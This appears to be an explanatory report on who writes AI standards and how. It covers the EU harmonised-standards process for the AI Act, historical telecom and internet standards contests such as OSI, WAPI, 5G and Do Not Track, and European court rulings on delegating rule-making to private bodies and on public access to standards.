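# Who writes AI standards, and whether those standards are good enough

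## What AI standards are and how they are made

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or recommendations, such as those that fix the dimensions of shipping containers or the format of Wi-Fi signals. Over roughly the past decade, companies, governments and researchers have begun to write standards for artificial intelligence (AI), on matters such as how a developer should manage risks, keep logs, check training data or measure accuracy. Private bodies publish most of these standards. The European Union (EU)'s 2012 standardisation regulation defines standards as voluntary specifications for products, processes and services. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract gives it force, but laws increasingly do so, or come close. The EU's AI Act of 2024 states in general terms what providers of high-risk AI systems (such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical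 devices) must achieve, and relies on a committee of outside experts to work out much of the detail.

### Requirements, recommendations and what a standard covers

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a user must meet to claim conformity, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the consultation draft of the first European standard for the AI Act, uses all three. Under that draft, a provider (the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market) shall give responsibility for quality management to staff with relevant expertise. It should encourage alignment across its departments, but could still claim conformity without doing so. It may outsource roles to other firms, though it stays responsible for what they do.

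EN 18286 is a management system standard, which is a type of process standard. It governs how an organisation runs its work (policies, roles, records, reviews), not how its product must perform, so two providers could both conform while selling systems of very different accuracy. In the draft, "quality" means meeting regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, it also includes meeting customers' expectations.

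A performance standard applies to the product itself and sets either the result it must reach or the way to measure that result. Most of the AI examples cover measurement. One is ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of systems that classify, predict, cluster or recommend. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality and standards portal, lists it as still in preparation in July 2026. A measurement method does not by itself set a threshold, since experts can agree on how to calculate an error rate without agreeing on what rate is too high.

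### The bodies

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and BSI in the United Kingdom. According to Portail Qualité, their joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing 48 more. Governments pay attention to these standards partly because World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists the principles that international standards should satisfy, including openness, transparency and consensus.

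CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, with members in 34 countries. Since June 2021 they have run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. Companies and other organisations take part directly in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, rather than through national delegations as in CEN and CENELEC.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states, though companies can join its technical work. IEEE is a professional association of engineers whose standards arm has published a series on the ethical design of AI and other autonomous systems.

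NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) is a US government measurement institute without regulatory powers. It publishes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. The US representative at ISO is ANSI, a private organisation, rather than NIST.

China's national technical committees work under a state agency, the Standardization Administration of China. TC 260 covers cybersecurity and much of AI safety, and a subcommittee of TC 28 follows the work of SC 42.

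All of these bodies compete with consortia, which are groups of companies or other members that write specifications outside the formal standards bodies and under their own rules. One example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021 to record the origin of images and video.

### Law and standards in the EU since 1985

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each product, which was slow. In 1985 they switched to what they called the New Approach. Under it, the European Commission wrote in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the law contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail. An essential requirement states a result to achieve or a hazard to address, but leaves the technical solution open. The AI Act's essential requirements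 for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For instance, the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and a standard sets out what a provider must build, test and document to achieve this.

A harmonised standard is one that a European body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. Using a harmonised standard is optional. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, a provider may also rely on common specifications (technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself when suitable standards are missing), on other standards, or on its own solution. If it uses either of the last two, it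 has to document and justify its measures, with objective evidence that they meet every essential requirement. This extra work explains why so many companies care about what goes into harmonised standards.

### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, is the first of these standards to go the whole way.

The EU's AI standards began with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order for standards. Commission officials consult stakeholders and other departments, then take the request to the Committee on Standards, where the member states vote on it. They also directly consult four EU-funded organisations: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small firms. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, though they then usually invite the Commission to keep negotiating, according to a training session by CEN-CENELEC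 (2021). They accepted the request for AI. The Commission issued it in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law. It covers ten areas, including quality management. SC 42 already had a management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for this purpose, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense.

Working Group 2 of JTC 21 was responsible for the drafting. National standards bodies nominate experts to such groups. CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026) also gives the four recognised stakeholder organisations the right to join any working group as experts and to sit in the parent committee as observers. One of them, SBS, supplies the convenor of Working Group 2. Seven Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as counsellors. They attend, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they neither draft nor vote. The public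 has no access at this stage. Working documents stay within the standards system, and the code of conduct bars participants from passing on unminuted remarks in a way that identifies the speaker or the speaker's employer without consent.

A draft is ready to leave the group when the convenor judges, with the group's agreement, that there is consensus, without a national ballot. The ISO/IEC definition of consensus, in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), is "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires a process in which participants try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. A lone objector therefore cannot block a text, and neither can a group whose objection the others regard as minor. The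 definition sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on who decides which objections are substantial and which interests are important.

At the next stage, the public enquiry, consensus is determined by a vote rather than by judging whether the people in a meeting agree. The national bodies circulate the draft, and anyone in a member country may comment, including people who don't belong to their national body (ETUC, 2025). Only the national standards bodies can vote, under what CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* calls the national delegation principle. Each may approve, disapprove or abstain, and its vote is supposed to reflect the balance of opinion in its country. To find that balance, it usually relies on a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the European or international one and decides how the country will comment and vote. In Luxembourg, a single committee of 28 delegates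 mirrors both SC 42 and JTC 21. Germany has a more specialised one, which DIN (2026) lists beside Working Group 2 as responsible for this standard. If a mirror committee cannot agree, CEN expects the country to abstain.

CEN weights national votes by population, according to *How we work*, a guide from CEN/TC 278, its committee on transport systems. Following a 2022 change in EU law, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for two counts of each ballot on a standard that the Commission has requested, one of all members and one of the members from the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the results differ, the EEA count decides. The British, Swiss, Turkish, Serbian and North Macedonian bodies can send experts, comment and vote on an AI Act standard, but they cannot pass or block it against an EEA majority.

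The four stakeholder organisations have no vote. They may file a favourable or unfavourable opinion, which voters can see while the ballot is open but which has no effect on the result. In its slides in CEN-CENELEC's presentation, ETUC describes this right as "nice to have" but with limited power. To influence the vote, ETUC would have to work through the 34 national bodies, and it does not have an expert for each one.

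The last ballot is the Formal Vote, in which the national bodies vote on a text that can no longer change in substance. Technical comments made at this point are left for the next edition. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip the Formal Vote after a positive enquiry, as part of a set of measures that *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described as exceptional. The catalogue record for EN 18286 in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a vote for formal approval closing in June 2026, so that standard seems to have gone through a Formal Vote anyway.

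*Improving the EN Development Process* sets out CEN-CENELEC's plans to make skipping the Formal Vote, now an exception, the default for standards on any subject from early 2027. A standard would go straight from a positive enquiry to publication unless the committee made technical changes in between. This would save time, but it would also give a committee in a hurry a reason not to make technical changes in response to public comments, because any such change would bring back the vote.

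After approval, CEN and CENELEC publish the text, and every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. EN 18286 reached this stage in July 2026. Publication alone does not give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission has to review the standard and cite it, and the standards bodies and their members have no vote at this stage. The Commission often relies on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but for AI it chose its own staff, mainly in its AI Office. They work from a checklist, under which a standard should be consistent with the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence or resources of a company. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with EN 18286, in which nearly every requirement falls on the provider's organisation, although the AI Act itself obliges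 providers to have a quality management system. About a dozen officials rehearsed the review on all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it may not rewrite one. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it insisted that technical content is the responsibility of the standards bodies. It therefore has much more power when it orders the work and when it accepts or rejects the result than while the standard is being drafted. It cited EN 18286 in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. A member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

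### Open questions and the evidence on them

People disagree about whether this system serves the public well when the subject is AI, and the evidence differs from question to question. Membership counts show how many committee seats companies fill, while interviews and inside accounts give some idea of who prevails in the committees. Statutes, court rulings and legal argument bear on whether legislators may hand over so much to private bodies, and on what protection a developer gains by complying. Evidence about whose interests end up in the standards comes from comparisons of the texts, government records, case studies of consortia, and older contests over telecommunications and internet standards. Timelines of drafts and deadlines show whether committees keep pace with the technology. The hardest question is whether standards can deal with the gravest risks from the most capable models.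 Answering it depends partly on experiments that check whether AI tests measure what their designers intend, and partly on reports from the few safety researchers who have joined the committees.

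## Historical cases: standards contests in telecommunications and the internet

AI standards are too recent to have much of a track record, so this section looks at six well-known older contests over computer networks, Wi-Fi, mobile phones and the web. They bear on how fast a committee can work, what a government can impose, and how public interests fare against commercial ones. They are a skewed sample because they are famous for being fought over, while most standards go through without much public dispute and few historians write about those. These cases can show that an outcome is possible but give little idea of how often it happens.

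### OSI and TCP/IP

In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO to form a committee on standards that would let computers of any make exchange data. ISO agreed, and the project became known as Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), the aim was partly to let smaller firms compete with IBM and with the state telephone monopolies, which favoured designs that protected their existing businesses.

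IBM and the telephone engineers also took part, because the rules entitled any interested party to do so. John Day, a member of the US delegation, later recalled that IBM's representatives played the quarrelling delegates "like a violin". The main technical dispute was over how data should travel. Many computer scientists wanted the network to send each packet separately, with no prior connection between sender and receiver. The telephone engineers wanted a "virtual circuit", a connection set up in advance, as in a phone call. Neither side gave way, so the committee put both options into OSI, which made it larger and more complicated. Delegates also argued over whether a text should read "will comply" or "should comply". Russell treats this as trivial, though the choice of word determines whether the text is a requirement or a recommendation.

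For most of the 1980s OSI looked certain to win. Almost every government preferred it and regarded the Internet as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). In 1988 even the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers starting in August 1990.

A much smaller group developed the Internet's protocols, TCP/IP. Vint Cerf had chaired an earlier international effort, but the telephone companies' standards committee rejected its proposal in 1975. He left to work with Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop protocols with a small community of contractors. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so contractors had to switch or lose their connection.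 Anyone could implement TCP/IP for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the de facto world standard.

Accounts differ on why OSI lost to TCP/IP. Russell blames OSI's commitment to openness, which brought in rivals with incompatible plans and gave them room to obstruct. In *OSI*, a post to an Internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) called Russell's article largely accurate but thought it dwelt too much on the standards process. He thought TCP/IP's head start was a very big factor, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a slow committee gives its competitors time to build up users.

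Russell and Crocker also disagree about 1992, when the Internet's leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol to fix a looming problem with addresses. Engineers revolted at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group that develops Internet standards. Russell attributes this to prejudice against anything from OSI. In *OSI* (2013), Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers objected to a board choosing it before the IETF had finished comparing the candidates. The episode is remembered for a slogan that *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* traces to the engineer David Clark: "We reject: kings, presidents, and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

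The slogan describes the Internet of 1992 better than the earlier work that produced TCP/IP. A review of Russell's 2014 book, *Open Standards and the Digital Age*, remarks on how autocratic much of that work was. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises the book as arguing that OSI's governance was in an important sense more open, while the designers of TCP/IP had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. The economist Timothy Simcoe later measured how the IETF slowed as commercial interests moved in.

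TCP/IP is an awkward model for anyone who wants AI standards to come out faster. It was developed quickly because one funder could pay for the work and force its contractors to adopt the result. In AI, the organisations best placed to do something similar are probably the largest developers, so trying to match that speed could mean letting them write their own rules.

### WAPI, 5G codes and New IP

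Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme was easy to break, and in 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry set up a group, including Huawei and Lenovo, to write a better one. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, follows the resulting standard of the same name from its drafting to its defeat. In November 2003 the Chinese government announced that from December it would ban making, importing or selling wireless network equipment that did not use WAPI. It treated the algorithm as a state secret and gave it to only eleven Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have to license it from one of these companies, often a competitor.

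After protests, the Chinese government gave foreign firms a grace period until June 2004. Intel announced it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and three senior US administration officials wrote to two Chinese vice premiers. Founder was the only computer maker to report getting its WAPI products certified, and its access points were expensive to produce and incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. In April 2004 China suspended the requirement indefinitely. In return, the US promised to ease some export restrictions and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

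Trade law seems to have favoured the US side. WTO members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate goal. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005) argued that Wi-Fi was such a standard and that China would probably have lost a case, partly because it was unclear whether WAPI was any more secure. Gao considers WAPI technically superior. The two governments settled, so no WTO panel ruled. The rule gives countries a strong reason to get their own technology accepted internationally, and in July 2004 China submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC.

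In March 2006, eight of the 30 countries voting on WAPI supported it, by Gao's count, while 24 of 31 supported 802.11i, the new security standard from IEEE, the engineers' association behind Wi-Fi. InformationWeek reported different shares, 22% and 86%, but the same outcome. Some opponents worried about WAPI's secret algorithm because they could not rule out a backdoor. Others objected that WAPI was incompatible with the Wi-Fi equipment people already owned.

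Some of China's complaints about the procedure look fair. The US had denied visas to three of the five Chinese representatives due to attend a meeting in Florida, and the organisers of the next meeting took WAPI off the agenda. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reported that the Chinese standards group accused its rivals of spreading false information after the vote. Some ISO members also noticed intense lobbying by IEEE. Even so, a fairer process probably would not have saved a secret design that did not work with some 200 million existing devices.

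Ten years later, Chinese companies had much more success by working inside an international body. In 2016 the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a group of regional standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, had to choose channel codes for 5G, which add redundant data to a signal so that the receiver can correct errors. Qualcomm, Samsung and others favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. Huawei promoted polar codes, which the Turkish scientist Erdal Arıkan had invented. A third camp wanted to combine LDPC with the turbo codes already used in 3G and 4G.

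The chairman's notes, quoted in 3GPP's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), called for companies to agree on both the decision and the technical observations behind it. The observations settled little. In 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), Ericsson, Orange, LG, Sony and others called polar codes a significant risk because nobody had yet built a commercial implementation. Huawei's side cited simulations in which polar codes did better on short blocks of data.

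At the October meeting in Lisbon, the companies chose LDPC for large blocks of data. At the November meeting in Nevada, they chose polar codes for the control channels, which carry the instructions that coordinate a phone with the network. Caixin's *China Finds Place at Global Tech Table with 5G Win* (2016) reported this as a major advance for Beijing. The compromise may last for decades, since the 6G study takes both codes as its baseline, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026).

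Sources disagree about whether the Chinese state decided the outcome. In Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* (2021), the US security analyst Laura Bate says that Lenovo voted for Qualcomm's proposal, then changed its vote after a patriotic backlash at home. But in China Policy's *global 5G standards*, Lenovo's vice president Huang Ying says that the company first backed LDPC, as many Chinese and foreign firms did, and switched for the Nevada meeting after talks with Huawei. A proposal needed more than 71% of the votes, so a compromise was likely. The dates support Huang's account, because the backlash came in 2018, well after the vote.

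The companies' own proposals are mixed evidence of national coordination. In August, ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo all signed a proposal for LDPC, and by October all four had signed one for polar codes, which could be a sign of coordination. But the American firm InterDigital made the same switch, and Deutsche Telekom had supported polar codes from August. Whether or not the Chinese companies coordinated in 2016, the backlash probably made it harder for any of them to vote against Huawei afterwards. Lenovo's co-founder publicly promised that Lenovo would not do so again.

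In 2018 the US committee that reviews foreign investment warned that Broadcom's proposed takeover of Qualcomm could lead to Chinese dominance of 5G standards. Greenbaum (2018) argues that this was not a legitimate national security concern, even if the committee's other concerns were. Data on participation also suggest that the threat was smaller than the committee feared. Baron and Kanevskaia (2023), in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, report that Chinese participants held a smaller share of working group chairs than of attendance at 3GPP, the IETF and IEEE's Wi-Fi group. However, Huawei sent more people to each of them than any other organisation did.

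Huawei was less successful when it tried to move the debate to a different body. In 2019, it and Chinese partners presented the ITU with "New IP", a plan to redesign the Internet's basic protocols. Supporters said existing protocols could not guarantee the short delays needed for future uses such as holographic calls. Critics feared that the design would make it easier for governments to monitor and control traffic. They also objected to the venue, because states make the final decisions at the ITU, while the IETF is open to any engineer. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, opponents saw New IP as a challenge to the whole non-governmental model of Internet standards. The IETF replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs supporters described. The ITU did not adopt New IP, though parts of it later reappeared under other names. Several bodies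 now write AI standards, so the choice of venue is again part of the contest.

### Do Not Track and Encrypted Media Extensions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members include companies, universities and non-profit groups, writes standards for the web. In 2011 it set up a working group on Do Not Track, a signal that browsers would send to websites when users did not want to be tracked. Advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy advocates joined the group.

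The W3C's Do Not Track group easily defined the signal a browser would send, but could not agree on what a website had to do when it received one. Privacy advocates wanted to limit data collection, while advertisers were willing to stop some targeting but wanted to keep collecting data for other purposes. They also argued about defaults. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its browser would send the signal automatically, advertisers replied that an automatic signal did not express a real choice by the user and that they need not honour it. The advertisers' main US alliance left the group in 2013. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard because too few websites had adopted the signal.

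Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) met strong opposition too, but the W3C approved it. EME gives web pages a common way to work with the copy-protection software on a user's device, so that services such as Netflix can play protected films without a plug-in. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that US law can make it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for a researcher looking for security flaws. The EFF proposed a compromise in which W3C members would promise not to sue people who bypassed EME for lawful purposes.

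The members did not agree on such a promise. In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, overruled the objections. He argued that copy protection would exist with or without a standard, and that users were safer with it inside the browser than in separate apps. The EFF appealed, but the members backed EME by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The EFF resigned from the W3C on the day the standard came out. Baron and Kanevskaia cite EME as an example of a standards body overriding a significant part of its own community.

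Advertisers could stop Do Not Track by walking out because it could not work without them, but the EFF's departure could not stop EME because the major browsers already supported it. Consumer groups and unions on AI standards committees are probably closer to the EFF's position, since a developer can ship its product without their agreement.

### Interoperability standards and safety standards

Most of these contests concerned interoperability, the ability of different products to work together. Such standards need little outside enforcement, because a phone built with the wrong channel code cannot connect, and its manufacturer finds out without an inspector. Patents add a further reward, because a company whose invention gets into the standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses it.

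Safety standards lack this mechanism. A developer that skips a test for dangerous behaviour can still sell a model that works, and may get it to market sooner. Customers usually cannot tell, and some of the potential harm falls on other people. (Protocols that connect AI agents with tools and with each other are an exception, since these are interoperability standards.)

Even in network standards, security tends to be neglected when the network works without it. PITG's *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal* (2025), a summary by the researcher Niels ten Oever of three studies he co-authored, reports that known security flaws in telecommunications standards often go unfixed for years, even when the fix is simple. He suggests that Western intelligence agencies may benefit from the delay, and that European and North American governments used the same process to build in surveillance access.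 His claim about motives is weaker than his claim about the flaws, because it is hard to prove why a committee did nothing. Still, phones connect even with the flaws, so there is little commercial pressure to fix them.

Do Not Track is therefore the closest of the six to an AI safety standard. A website that ignored the signal worked just as well as before and probably earned more from advertising.

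The relevance of the OSI case to AI safety depends on which explanation of it is right. If Chiappa is right about the head start, much of the case does not apply, because a safety procedure does not become much more useful to one developer when others adopt it. Russell's explanation applies much better, because AI committees also seek consensus among rivals and so could be just as slow and open to obstruction.

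A committee that cannot agree may also put both sides' preferences into the text, as happened with OSI and 5G. This worked in 5G because each code had a fixed role. A safety standard that let developers choose between a demanding test and an easy one would be much less useful, since most developers would have a reason to pick the easy one.

The network cases probably give too pessimistic a picture of government mandates. The US order to buy OSI products and the Chinese order to use WAPI each went against a technology that people already used to connect with each other. Obeying a safety rule may raise a company's costs, but it does not cut the company off from its customers. California has since given legal force to Global Privacy Control, a browser signal much like Do Not Track that opts the user out of having their data sold or shared. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million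 to settle a case brought partly because it had ignored the signal. However, regulators can test from outside how a website responds to a signal, while checking whether an AI developer followed a risk management procedure usually requires access to its records and staff.

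## Court rulings and legal argument: may lawmaking be handed to private standards bodies?

Lawyers have argued for decades about how much the EU may leave to private standards bodies. The AI Act makes the question more pressing because it covers fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, while earlier laws that relied on harmonised standards mostly dealt with product safety.

### The objection

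The objection starts from terms that the Act leaves open. Article 9 requires a provider to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Article 10 requires "appropriate" management of data, including steps to detect and reduce bias. The European Commission has ordered standards on both subjects, and noted in its revised request that the presumption of conformity can extend to all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. If a standard defines what is acceptable, a provider that follows it can presume it has done enough. A private committee whose members voters cannot remove will then have decided how much protection people get.

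Bias illustrates why critics call such decisions political. A bank might want a credit score to mean the same probability of default in every ethnic group. It might also want to wrongly reject the same share of good borrowers in each group, and to wrongly accept the same share of bad ones. When default rates differ between the groups, it is generally mathematically impossible for an imperfect score to meet all three aims, so somebody has to decide which matters most.

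Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry presents such choices as purely technical when they are highly political. Academic lawyers have made similar points since the Act was a draft. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias?* that the Act outsources difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They add, as other commentators have, that a standards body must either answer these questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among groups that may never agree.

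Davis and Schmidt also see advantages in using standards. Legislators can keep the law general enough to survive changes in technology, and companies get more certainty about what to do. Davis and Schmidt concede that it is easier to criticise the use of standards than to find an alternative within the Act.

A committee may avoid the political choice. By mid-2025 JTC 21 had approved two documents on data quality and bias, neither of them a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt find that both avoid directly addressing the disputed questions. A standard could require each provider to choose a fairness measure and document its reasons. The committee would then not be making law, but leaving the choice to the company that sells the system is hardly more democratic.

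### Rulings on delegated power

The leading case on delegation, *Meroni* (1958), concerned a fund that subsidised imported scrap metal. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had left two private bodies to run the fund. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand to pay into it, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria. The institution may not delegate a discretion so wide that the recipient can make policy, because that would transfer responsibility to a body not given it by the treaty. It also may not free the recipient from duties that would bind the institution itself, such as giving reasons for decisions.

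Critics of the AI Act argue that the power to define acceptable risk is this kind of wide discretion. Defenders reply that the Commission has not delegated anything, because CEN and CENELEC write standards whether or not anyone asks them to, and a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The Court has not yet struck down a harmonised standard on *Meroni* grounds. It has also become more relaxed about delegation generally. In 2014 it allowed an EU agency to ban certain short sales of shares because legislation and judicial review limited the agency's discretion. But that agency was a public body, so the ruling offers limited support for delegation to private ones.

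*Fra.bo* (2012) addressed whether the EU's rules on free movement of goods bind a private association. DVGW, a German association for the gas and water industry, cancelled its certificate for copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company, because Fra.bo had not submitted a satisfactory report on a 3,000-hour test of the seals. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and selling uncertified ones in Germany was very difficult. DVGW argued that the rules bound only states, but the Court held that they applied to DVGW because it in effect controlled access to the German market. The ruling undermines the argument that a standard is harmless because it is voluntary, since the Court considered what happened to companies that did not comply. But it concerned trade barriers and does not give citizens a right to challenge a standard that protects them too little.

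The Court dealt directly with harmonised standards in *James Elliott* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such material, although a private body had written it. The Court of Justice said it could, because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. It relied heavily on the fact that the Commission orders the standard, monitors the work and decides on citation, and that the law's essential requirements limit what the standard may contain. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock met the terms of a contract.

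Both sides can cite *James Elliott*. The Court treated the use of private standards as a normal way of implementing EU law, which suggests that it sees no basic flaw in the practice. But if the Commission's control is what makes the system acceptable, the Commission has to exercise that control. The case also concerned crushed rock, which an engineer can test for fitness for use. The Court has not said whether the same degree of control would be enough for a standard on discrimination.

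### Rulings on public access

Once a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it. But standards bodies own the copyright in their texts and fund much of their work by selling them.

In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a Dutch anti-smoking foundation challenged how the EU measures cigarette emissions. An EU directive caps tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Smokers inhale more than the machine does because their fingers and lips partly cover tiny ventilation holes in the filter. The foundation also objected that the public could not read the ISO standards in the Official Journal.

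The Court upheld the directive. It said that legislators may refer to ISO standards without publishing them, and that these unpublished standards bind companies, which can get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public. The choice of test method can also affect health, because a legal limit on tar protects smokers less if the test underestimates what they inhale.

The most important case on access to standards began in 2018, when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. The standards supported EU laws on toy safety and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, citing copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In the appeal to the Court of Justice, *Opinion of Advocate General Medina* (2023) proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright.

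In March 2024 the Court ruled for the two organisations on narrower grounds. EU law allows the Commission to withhold a document to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The Court found such an interest here, because people must be able to know the law to check whether others comply with it. It did not decide whether copyright applies. CEN and CENELEC welcomed this in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) and maintained that their copyright survives. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) cites a press release in which the winning side's lawyers claimed that the ruling would require "a full reset" of European standardisation, because national standards bodies could no longer sell documents that the Commission must give away.

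So far the change looks modest. Readers must log in with an EU account to see a requested standard, according to a European Commission decision (2025). The applicant in that case appealed in July 2024, after the legal deadline passed without an answer, and received the access link in November. For one standard, on environmental labels, the Commission said it held only the cover and foreword in English.

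ISO and IEC are trying to limit the ruling. In December 2024 they sued the Commission for releasing their international standards, as MLex reported in *EU Commission taken to court over disclosure of international standards* (2025). According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, never assessed whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and ignored possible harm to the EU's international relations. The court does not seem to have ruled yet. The outcome matters for AI because JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards as European ones. A win for ISO and IEC could make some of those harder to read for free, though it should not affect EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote itself.

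### Whether the safeguards are enough

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, as defenders of the system point out, but a small company may not be able to afford to prove compliance without one. Voluntary use also doesn't help a person whom an AI system has rejected for a loan, because the bank or its supplier decides whether to follow the standard.

Commission review is a stronger defence. After *James Elliott*, the European Commission wrote new guidance for officials who check standards and moved citations of standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section. It can also in effect order changes by refusing to cite a standard until the committee fixes it.

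This review works poorly when the law is vague, because officials have to compare the standard with the law. If a law capped the lead in a toy, an official could easily see whether a standard allowed too much. But when the law says only "acceptable", the official has no figure to compare the standard with, and either defers to the committee or substitutes their own judgement. *Meroni* requires objective criteria for review, and these are scarcest on the questions that critics care about most.

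One criterion in the Commission's checklist is that a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A committee can follow this rule when it describes how to keep logs, but it cannot set a threshold for acceptable risk without interpreting "acceptable". The rule pushes committees towards standards about process, which leave the provider to set the threshold.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard only on the ground that the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it covers. An objector would face the same difficulty as the official, and the Commission, having just approved the standard, would decide the objection.

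The argument from expertise is partly right. Few civil servants know how to test a medical AI system for robustness, and a rule written without that knowledge might be useless or impossible to follow. But knowing how to measure error rates does not make anyone an authority on how many errors patients should tolerate.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said the Commission was failing to ensure openness and accountability in the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. As a model, it proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

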